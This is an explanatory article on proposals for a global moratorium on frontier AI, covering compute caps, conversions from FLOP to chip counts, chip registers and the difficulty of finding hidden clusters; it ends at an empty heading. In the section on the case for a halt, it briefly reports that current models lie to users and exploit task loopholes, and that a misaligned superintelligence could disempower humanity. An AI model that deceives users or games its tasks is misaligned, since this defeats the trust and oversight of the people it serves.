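# Enforcing a global moratorium on frontier AI: compute caps, verification and the use of force

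## The proposals and what they would stop

A moratorium on frontier AI would be a binding halt, for a fixed or open-ended period, on developing AI models beyond an agreed limit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since March 2023, researchers and campaigners have published at least eight proposals for such a halt, three of them full treaty texts. Most of the proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most also rely on a compute cap, a legal ceiling on the computation anyone may use to train a model or on the computing speed of a group of chips. No state has adopted any of the eight.

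### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a list of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Nobody writes the weights by hand. A developer gives the model a task with a numerical score, typically predicting the next piece of a text, and a training program makes a huge number of small adjustments to the weights, each in the direction that improves the score. According to *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), the training data include a large share of all the quality text that people have ever written, plus images, sound and video. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer and solutions that work. Running the finished model (inference) also takes computation, and recent models use a great deal of it to reason through a hard problem before they answer.

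A frontier AI developer needs computation, algorithms, data and skilled people. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run used, while FLOP/s measures the rate. Aguirre estimated that the leading models of early 2025 took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, together they would need around a billion years to do that many.

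Developers do this much computation in months by connecting thousands of AI chips, processors built mainly to train or run AI models, into a cluster that can work on one task. The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100 chip. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rates the H100 at 990 trillion operations a second and counts other chips in H100-equivalents. At that rate, one H100 would take about 320 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousand would take about four months running constantly at full speed, but longer in practice because real clusters run well below their peak.

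Treaty drafters chose to restrict computation because the other ingredients of AI, algorithms and data, are so hard to control. Both are information, and people carry what they know across borders. Aguirre notes in the chapter *How to not build AGI* that software, unlike hardware, costs almost nothing to copy and can be altered instantly by anyone. AI chips are also expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so most individuals could not afford even a small cluster. The supply of chips also depends on a few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, NVIDIA designs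 most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

Another attraction of compute caps is that a regulator can count FLOP before a dangerous model exists. Tests of a model's abilities come later, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that such tests cannot find failures nobody thought to test for.

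Still, computation is an indirect measure. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Algorithms also keep getting more efficient, so a given level of capability requires less computation and the same cap permits more capable models each year. Every proposal that specifies a number therefore includes a procedure for changing it.

### Eight proposals, 2023 to 2026

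The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when TIME magazine ran *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. An open letter had just asked AI developers for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky thought was far too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters and all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Governments would also track every GPU (the graphics processors that do most AI work) sold. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. States would enforce the rules through multinational agreements and, as a last resort, be willing to bomb a rogue data center. The opinion piece gave no figure for the cap and named no institution to administer it.

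*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti (2023), followed in November with draft treaty language. Andrea Miotti, who then worked at Conjecture, a London AI company, borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. His draft forbids the development, possession and use of any system above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, and obliges states to regulate developers in a band below it. Read literally, the ban on possession would have taken OpenAI's GPT-4 out of service, since estimates put its training compute at about twenty times the limit. States are again the first enforcers. Each reports its own large concentrations of hardware, polices its own developers and rehearses emergency plans for halting a training run. The parties promise only to negotiate the creation of an international agency. The agency could then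 lift the threshold if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

*A Narrow Path*, published by staff of the campaign group ControlAI in October 2024, is a plan rather than a treaty text. Its first phase, "Safety", would create national laws and institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. "Stability" would add an international oversight system that can survive rivalry between states. In "Flourishing", scientists would work out how to build powerful AI under human control. The plan restricts much more than computation. The blogger starship006 (2024) listed its conditions: no AIs improving AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no "unbounded" AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below the superhuman level. starship006 thought these conditions fairly costly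 and the measures to enforce them likely to be unpopular.

In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), Aguirre proposes two caps, one on the total computation behind a model's output (10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times Miotti's figure) and one on the speed at which the model may run. The chip industry, backed by the US government, would do much of the enforcement. In an appendix, he has the US executive branch begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the cap. The request would cover every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. The US government would also press other countries to do the same and warn that it may lift the pause if they refuse. Licensing would follow within about a year. Chips could then help enforce the rules, because manufacturers can build in cryptographic features that tie a chip to a location, restrict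 which other chips it connects to, or switch it off when a license lapses. Aguirre doubts that a cap alone would stop every dangerous system short of superintelligence, so he also proposes strict legal liability for AI that is highly capable, highly autonomous and very general.

The June 2025 paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues proposes something closer to a set of tools. Most of the authors had no institutional affiliation, and one came from the campaign group PauseAI. Their "Compute Pause Button" would block training above a threshold through limits built into hardware, a registry that follows chips from factory to user, and export controls and production quotas. No single body would enforce it. Regulators would issue licenses, make seizures and impose fines, chipmakers would modify their products, and auditors would check the logs. The paper compares this division of labor to taxation, in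 which a tax code states the rule, employers withhold tax from wages, and audits later find who cheated. In arms control, the equivalent of the audit is called verification, the means by which parties check that others keep the rules. Enforcement in the broad sense is everything that makes the rules hold, from licensing and inspection to sanctions and force.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a book in three parts, which make the basic case that AI is dangerous, tell an invented story of how disaster might happen, and discuss what to do. The accompanying treaty draft is far more detailed than earlier proposals. It bans superintelligence and anything that materially advances toward it, prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and moves every cluster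 larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. The treaty presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors need not prove intent. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce it under a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. States that do not join would lose access to the chips. The drafters admit that they are not policymakers and that many of their numbers are guesses.

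That November, Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team reworked the scheme, keeping the main limits but changing who is in charge. Their council would start with only the United States and China and decide by consensus, while a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work. Training runs in a monitored band below the cap would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. People could keep using today's AI. The parties would restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide, impose sanctions on states that pursue superintelligence, and reserve the right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations if all else fails.

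The latest of the eight, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), appeared in the magazine Persuasion on 24 June. Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues for a treaty but does not draft one or give a FLOP figure. Each party would prevent the development of superintelligence on its own soil. Against outsiders, Miotti lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, but does not mention military strikes. He relies a good deal on data centers being easy to detect. Large AI data centers draw as much power as small cities, and he notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite imagery to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

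These eight proposals are not independent judgments. Three come from MIRI or its leading figures, three come from Miotti or the group he founded, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier MIRI work. The same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP appears in 2023 and twice in 2025, but because of these ties the repetition is weak evidence that the number is right. The widening scope of the proposals is more informative. The 2023 texts deal with large clusters and large training runs. By late 2025 the same circle of authors had concluded that a halt must also cover chip factories, research into algorithms, and clusters small enough for a university to own.

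### The case for a halt and the case against

The drafters' case for a halt begins with how AI is trained. A program sets a model's weights, so nobody can read the model's goals from them or write in better ones. Scher and colleagues point to current models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. A system far more capable than people, with goals nobody intended, could disempower humanity permanently, leaving no chance to try again. They report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. No company can stop alone while its rivals carry on, and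 waiting makes a halt harder to verify because hardware spreads. Scher and colleagues also list the drawbacks of a halt: lost benefits, new openings for authoritarian abuse (though fewer, they think, than on the present course), the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information, and losses for industry and financial markets.

The two main objections to a moratorium are that the risk from AI is lower than supporters claim and that a halt would do harm of its own. An anonymous reader of Yudkowsky's essay on the forum LessWrong raised both, putting the risk of ruin at something like 1 percent and citing public attitudes to civilian nuclear power since the 1950s as a reason to expect harm from restrictive regimes. The lower estimate does not settle much by itself, since a 1 percent chance of extinction is still far above what regulators accept elsewhere. The effects of a halt matter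 more. It would delay medical and scientific gains that people alive now may need, and it would give governments new powers over research and computing, which they might keep or use for something else. If the halt then failed to hold, these harms would not have prevented the dangerous systems from being built.

Some critics of a moratorium would instead regulate the uses of AI, leaving developers free to experiment with models without licenses or technical standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which describes this position, warns that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models. Others would slow development. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published a plan in July 2026 that would spread the approach to superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If governments made such a slowdown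 binding, they would presumably need many of the same inspectors as a moratorium.

### How much someone would have to control

The burden of a halt depends on how much its enforcers must control, and the proposals disagree about how much that is. Controlling a few hundred large data centers might be enough. Aguirre is the most optimistic. He expects verification to require the cooperation of a handful of large companies, without intrusive surveillance of everyone else, because so few firms can make the chips.

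MIRI's agreement would require controlling an industry and its researchers. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is about what a well-funded university lab has. The research limits cover training methods, more efficient chips and ways of spreading a training run over many sites, so enforcing them would require someone to read the papers and interview the scientists.

A moratorium could also end up restricting computing in general. Aguirre concedes that as hardware gets faster, a fixed cap will apply to smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps to single chips. Miotti thinks that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could shrink so much that monitoring becomes impossible.

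Which of these is right depends partly on hidden capacity, meaning a stock of chips that is large enough to break the cap and whose location the inspectors do not know. To address this, the drafters propose challenge inspections, which are made at short notice at a site that one party suspects. It also depends on breakout time, the time a state would need to build the forbidden system after it starts to break or leave the agreement. A breakout time of two years would leave the other parties room for talks and sanctions, but with only two months they may have to choose between using force and letting the state build the system.

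## What a compute cap forbids

The proposed limits on a training run differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, would stop some runs that cost less than a million dollars in rented chips. The highest, 10²⁷ FLOP, would stop only runs that cost several hundred million. Enforcing the lowest cap would require watching universities and startups as well as the big AI companies, while the highest concerns only a few companies and states.

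### The limits side by side

Five of the proposals include figures. The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same main limits as the agreement by Scher and colleagues. The figures for *A Narrow Path* are for its April 2025 edition, as listed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licensing, monitoring or reporting from | Limits on computing speed |
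|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023 treaty) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | 10²² FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (given as an example) | None given | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster (given as an example) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Forbidden above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, license from 10¹⁷ |
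| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Forbidden above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, reporting from 10¹⁸ |

The 10²⁵ figure in the "Pause Button" paper is less strict than it looks in a table. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite it as the kind of threshold that regulatory proposals use to trigger closer scrutiny. It became a strict limit only in the later list by Koopmanschap and Barten. Koopmanschap also worked on the "Pause Button" paper.

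Much of the gap between the 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ caps comes from their different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any AI can automate AI research. They also say nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they set their cap low because they think one set too high could be disastrous. Aguirre designed his cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and leaves less extreme systems to liability law and safety standards.

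The drafters also count different things. Scher and colleagues define training as any computation that adjusts a model's weights. This includes pre-training (the long initial run on a very large data set) and post-training (any later training), but not running the finished model. Aguirre counts all the computation that goes into a model's output.

Proposals differ even in the unit they count. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and with fewer bits they work faster but less precisely. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that leaves out most of the arithmetic in a modern training run, which chips do in the shorter formats. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't halve the count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

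### From FLOP to chips

An inspector looks for chips, so each cap has to be turned into a number of them. The H100's 990 trillion operations a second are for 16-bit numbers, and it does about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend some of that time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues therefore assume that a training run achieves half the 8-bit speed, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. The rest is arithmetic:

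- Speed of one chip: 2 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- Length of a 90-day run: 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds
- Output of one chip in 90 days: 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP
- Chips needed for 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (7.8 × 10²¹) ≈ 130

Raising the cap tenfold raises the number of chips needed tenfold. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. The other costs below are scaled from these figures and, like them, cover only the final run, not staff or earlier experiments.

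| Total computation | H100s for a 90-day run (arithmetic) | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1.3 | $7,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 13 | $70,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | $700,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | $7 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | $700 million |

These chip counts are low estimates. A developer who gets less computation out of each chip, or who uses 16-bit numbers, would need more. A longer run would need fewer chips, and a year-long run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP on about 32.

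The same method reproduces the figures that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, the largest group they would leave unmonitored. Sixteen chips do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At that rate, their owner could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP unnoticed in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the speed limits in *A Narrow Path* would require a license starting at about 100 H100s and forbid anything faster than about 10,000. Aguirre's limits would require reporting at about 1,000 H100s and impose a ban at about 100,000. His upper limit applies to how fast a single AI system may produce output, so a company could own more chips if it spread them over several systems.

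The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is stricter than its limit on total computation. If the speed limit applies to clusters, the largest legal cluster would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. In 90 days it would do less than a tenth of that. By contrast, Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 10²⁵ FLOP as examples, and a cluster running at that speed would pass that total in about 28 hours.

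### Small clusters, old models and exemptions

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would be easy to evade if an owner could divide the chips between two rooms. Scher and colleagues therefore define a cluster broadly. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work jointly on a task, or if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than ordinary internet connections. A cluster also exceeds the limit if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, a rule the drafters added to hinder training spread over many small sites. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building are over the limit, as is every supercomputer.

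They chose a limit of 16 H100s as a compromise. Very few individuals own that many, and a much lower limit would be harder to enforce because small clusters are hard to find. Still, they think the limit might have to drop to eight. Owners of clusters above the limit would generally keep them. A big data center could stay where it is, under monitoring. The owner of a smaller cluster that is still above the limit might have to move the chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

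The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist when the agreement starts. Many of these took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and developers have published the weights of a good number of them, so anyone can download and run a copy. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent this. They hope to prevent large modifications, so they treat all further training of an older model as post-training and allow a tenth of the usual limit. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days (arithmetic), so the limit on cluster size gives much weaker protection for this rule than for the main cap.

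The agreement also lets the technical body that runs it authorize training for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe, unless a member of the council objects. Such a project might get permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or a presumption of approval below that threshold. These exemptions narrow the ban, and they require an official to judge what a system is for and whether it is safe, which a plain FLOP count avoids.

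### Which models lie above the caps

Scher and colleagues proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, well below what developers had already used to train some models. In mid-2025 they counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and the number will have grown since. Several were far from the largest of their time. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for its openly published gpt-oss-120B. Under the agreement, a developer training a replacement for one of these models from scratch could use at most between a fifth and a third of the original computation.

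A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow those three but rule out another GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ by the estimates mentioned earlier. A cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed every model from early 2025, if Aguirre is right that the leading ones took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. But training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At that pace, it would rise from 10²⁶ in early 2025 to 10²⁷ about twenty months later, in the autumn of 2026, so a cap of 10²⁷ could by now constrain the largest developers immediately.

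Much AI work would remain legal even under the strictest of these training limits. Scher and colleagues would let anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. They regard models of that size as innocuous so far, and think hobbyists are unlikely to exceed that limit by accident. Writing better prompts for an existing model would also be allowed, since it changes no weights. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the training code, give inspectors access to all the data, and use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

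Miotti's treaty would start regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of that level. A single H100 can do that much computation in under two weeks (arithmetic). The treaty's parties would have to make every developer who reaches the threshold follow safeguards, such as information security or outside audits, which in practice means regulating people who own a single high-end chip.

### Computation as a proxy for danger

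A cap on FLOP is useful only if FLOP is related to danger. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describe the connection as a chain of correlations. More computation lowers a model's loss, the measure of its errors on the training task, following measured relationships called scaling laws. A lower loss usually goes with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues goals nobody intended.

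Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do and how much harm it can cause. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of those tasks even larger models improved again. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss declines smoothly. The harm a model can do also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. As a result, some models trained with a lot of compute pose little risk, and some small ones may pose a lot.

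Heim and Koessler nevertheless consider training computation the best available trigger for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's data or model design. With a given method, using much less computation produces a worse model. But they would use it only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report to the government above 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler advise against using FLOP alone to decide which safety measures a developer must ultimately take, and they think stricter requirements call for higher thresholds.

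The strict moratorium drafts go against both pieces of advice. Scher and colleagues would forbid training at a tenth of the compute threshold at which the EU asks for tests. A developer loses some time and money when a first filter flags a harmless model, but a ban that covers the model keeps everyone from having it.

The drafters know that the measure is crude. Miotti's treaty text describes its thresholds as imperfect proxies, and also bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little computation they take. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what a system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A cap on capability would therefore take effect only once the dangerous model existed. Enforcers would then also have to control how people run models, which requires more intrusive measures than controlling training.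 This is a strong argument for capping compute if you believe that one failure could be final, but it is much less persuasive if you expect dangerous abilities to appear gradually and in tests, because you could wait for the tests.

Al Ramiah and colleagues reject tests as the main trigger but suggest using a broad set of them to adjust the cap. If a new model matched an older one's scores with less computation, regulators would lower the limit, keeping a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators can also have reasons to raise a threshold, for instance if models above it prove harmless or if it covers so many small developers that oversight becomes too expensive. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, the director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council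 approved it, and either the United States or China could block approval.

Arms control treaties have set numerical limits before, and Scher and colleagues cite three examples. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. The other two treaties set caps below what states already had. The naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit the tonnage of their warships and scrapped dozens of large ships to comply, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. A clear number avoids disputes over wording, but FLOP is a much less direct measure of what the other side fears than the size of an explosion or a battleship.

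### Capability that the count misses

Post-training is the best-documented way to make a model more capable without adding much to the computation counted toward a cap. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. It usually used about 1 percent as much computation as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures predate the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced later in 2024, so the share may well be higher now.

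They recommend leaving post-training out of the count. Their reasons are that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that the extra FLOP hardly matter, and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at companies that didn't build it. That makes sense for a notification rule, but in a ban it would be a loophole, since a developer near the cap could move as much work as possible into post-training.

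Scher and colleagues do count post-training compute, but their limit of 10²³ FLOP is generous by 2024 standards. It is 1 percent of the compute for a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train, which was the usual share for post-training. The limit also applies to each run separately, with no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A patient developer could do a series of runs just under 10²² FLOP, each taking about a week on 16 H100s, without having to report any of them. Larger runs would at least need approval, and inspectors would reject methods that were not on the approved list. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* instead requires a license for modifications that make a model more capable, regardless of the FLOP used. That addresses the actual concern, but someone still has to measure capability.

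Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with, because reasoning models perform better with more of it and a cap on training does not limit it. Scher and colleagues call OpenAI's reasoning models an early sign that their approach could weaken, and warn that a new method making much better use of such computation would seriously endanger the agreement. They propose halting early, while existing models are still safe to run at length, and thought in 2025 that an agreement adopted soon would probably be sufficient. An early halt becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because a training cap cannot restrict stronger models that are already in use.

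Aguirre proposes a speed cap to limit use directly. He suggests that chips could enforce it by running a model for only a fixed amount of computation before they need new permission. But the cap is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s for a single system, so it would constrain only the very largest uses.

Distillation is a third way around the count. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Under Scher and colleagues' definitions, the compute used to generate those answers would not count, because it is use and not training. A recital of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes synthetic data generation in a model's total. Scher and colleagues rely on supervision instead. They list data generation among the methods that the rules cover, and inspectors could check where the training data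 came from for any run above 10²² FLOP, but nobody would check smaller runs. Miotti's ban on possessing models above the cap would in principle remove the large models that distillation depends on, but it could not recall copies of published weights already on private computers.

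## Finding the chips that already exist

Enforcing a compute cap depends on knowing where the chips are, and about 20 million frontier AI chips already exist. The big data centers are easy to find. Outsiders can probably also find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is hiding them. Smaller sites are much harder to find, yet about 130 H100s could reach the strictest cap, 10²⁴ FLOP, in 90 days. Only a government searching its own territory has much chance of finding a cluster that small, and other governments have to decide whether to believe what it reports.

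### From declaration to register

New chips will soon outnumber existing ones, but Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors must track the existing ones too, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, not on their share of the total. A register that covered 99 percent of 20 million chips would miss 200,000. If those were as fast as H100s, they could make up about 1,500 clusters of 130 chips. Scher and colleagues also reject a voluntary register, because some owners would refuse to join and the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding chips back. Today's chips also can't securely report from a distance what they are being used for, so inspectors need to know where the chips are and be able to reach them.

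Their agreement gives each state 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a facility declared to the Coalition Technical Body. By the same deadline, the state must submit a register with the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them, and then update it at least every 90 days. From then on, nobody may move AI chips, even within one country, without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

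The draft uses "consolidation" to mean gathering chips into fewer places. A state may not spread its chips over so many sites that inspectors can't keep up, and the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport. Clusters below a threshold somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, while larger data centers would stay in place. Governments could buy the chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move early. The US government could take private property for this purpose if it paid compensation, as the Fifth Amendment requires.

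Declaring and gathering weapons is a familiar first step in arms control. The naval powers exchanged lists of their large warships in 1922, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear sites. Those treaties mostly covered state property, but private companies own many of the chips and universities own some.

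An appendix to the agreement sets a slower schedule than the 120 days in the treaty text. Under it, the authorities monitor the largest clusters immediately and have two years to find the smallest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Day 10 |
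| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines for finding clusters roughly match how long a cluster of each size would need to break the cap, but the match is poor for clusters just below each size threshold. A cluster of 900 H100s could finish a forbidden run in 13 days (own calculation), but the authorities would have until day 100 to find it. Owners would have to report their clusters from the first day, so the delay matters mainly for clusters that go unreported.

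Starting with the largest sites would cover most of the world's AI chips quickly, because a few sites hold most of them. Scher and colleagues illustrate this with a statistical curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers already known to researchers, so the curve is weak evidence of how many unknown ones exist. They acknowledge that working in stages gives states more time to hide chips. To shorten that time, they want governments to start looking before the agreement takes effect, and to send staff to the major data centers on the first day to keep anyone from removing chips.

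### What a government can find at home

Within its own territory, a government can require owners to report their clusters and check the reports against several years of sales records from server manufacturers and from chipmakers such as NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei. It can also interview the technicians who install cooling equipment and send inspectors, who will recognize a data center once they are inside. Scher and colleagues also propose sting operations against smugglers, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers.

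The drafters rate each method by cluster size. Of the main methods, they consider only mandatory reporting very useful at every size down to 16 H100s. They expect sales records to become unreliable at around 100 chips, and inspections and interviews at around 16. They rate satellite images as no use at either size. These ratings are their own judgments, and they cite no trials of the methods.

Smuggling leaves a known gap in the sales records, because the official record for a smuggled chip ends with a buyer who no longer has it. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

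The agreement doesn't require states to find every chip. Below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, they would only have to make reasonable efforts to notice when someone is buying enough chips to build a larger cluster. The search would still extend well beyond the AI industry, to universities, startups and second-hand dealers.

Foreign governments see much less of this. They might check a sample of the sales records, accompany some chip transfers and interview a few people. That may be enough to show that another state is searching seriously for private clusters, but it does little to rule out a secret cluster run by the state itself, which is what its rivals will worry about most.

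### Why hidden capacity fails first

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined which part of a chip-based agreement would break down first. They start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to violate the agreement must be under control. Enforcers therefore have to prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, monitor every new chip, and find existing chips that were never declared. For each task, they try to find the cluster size below which the available measures stop working, which they call the enforcement breaking point.

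Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitored chips can be controlled at any cluster size. Inspectors can check each chip and, if they still have doubts, have the whole building's power cut. New chips also look manageable, because only a handful of companies can make them and governments could halt production if tracking failed. A lower cap makes both tasks more expensive, and theft during transport gets easier when a violator needs fewer chips, but there is no cluster size at which either task becomes impossible.

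Below some size, a hidden cluster becomes impossible to find, because smaller clusters can be housed in more ordinary-looking buildings, and inspectors have many more of those to consider. If the search fails, the authorities monitor only the chips that owners disclosed.

This ranking assumes that governments carry out the other two tasks well. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, disputes over sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other, as well as consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. Any of these could cause trouble before a hidden cluster does. Their analysis also has a hopeful implication for a moratorium, though. If governments reliably track every new chip from the day the agreement starts, the hidden stock can't grow, so they need to find it only once.

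Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden chips the hardest task, and existing plans cover it least. They sorted the measures in eight proposals and verification studies and found fifteen kinds for controlling monitored chips, eleven for new chips and eight for finding hidden ones. By their count, the "Pause Button" paper and Aguirre's plan include none of these eight kinds. Aguirre's plan therefore assumes that no large stock of chips is missing, which is a safer assumption under his high cap than under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

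### How much outsiders have found

The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research organization that catalogs the world's largest AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, staff find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research. They then use more images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and computing capacity.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the sites in the catalog held about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 percent. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

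That last number is a guess, which the paper uses as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million chips as fast as an H100 could do 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days (arithmetic), although nobody suggests the missing chips are all in one place.

The 15 percent figure understates what a determined search could achieve, because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. A government could ask the known owners where the other chips are. But Epoch said in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power.

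### Detection limits by size

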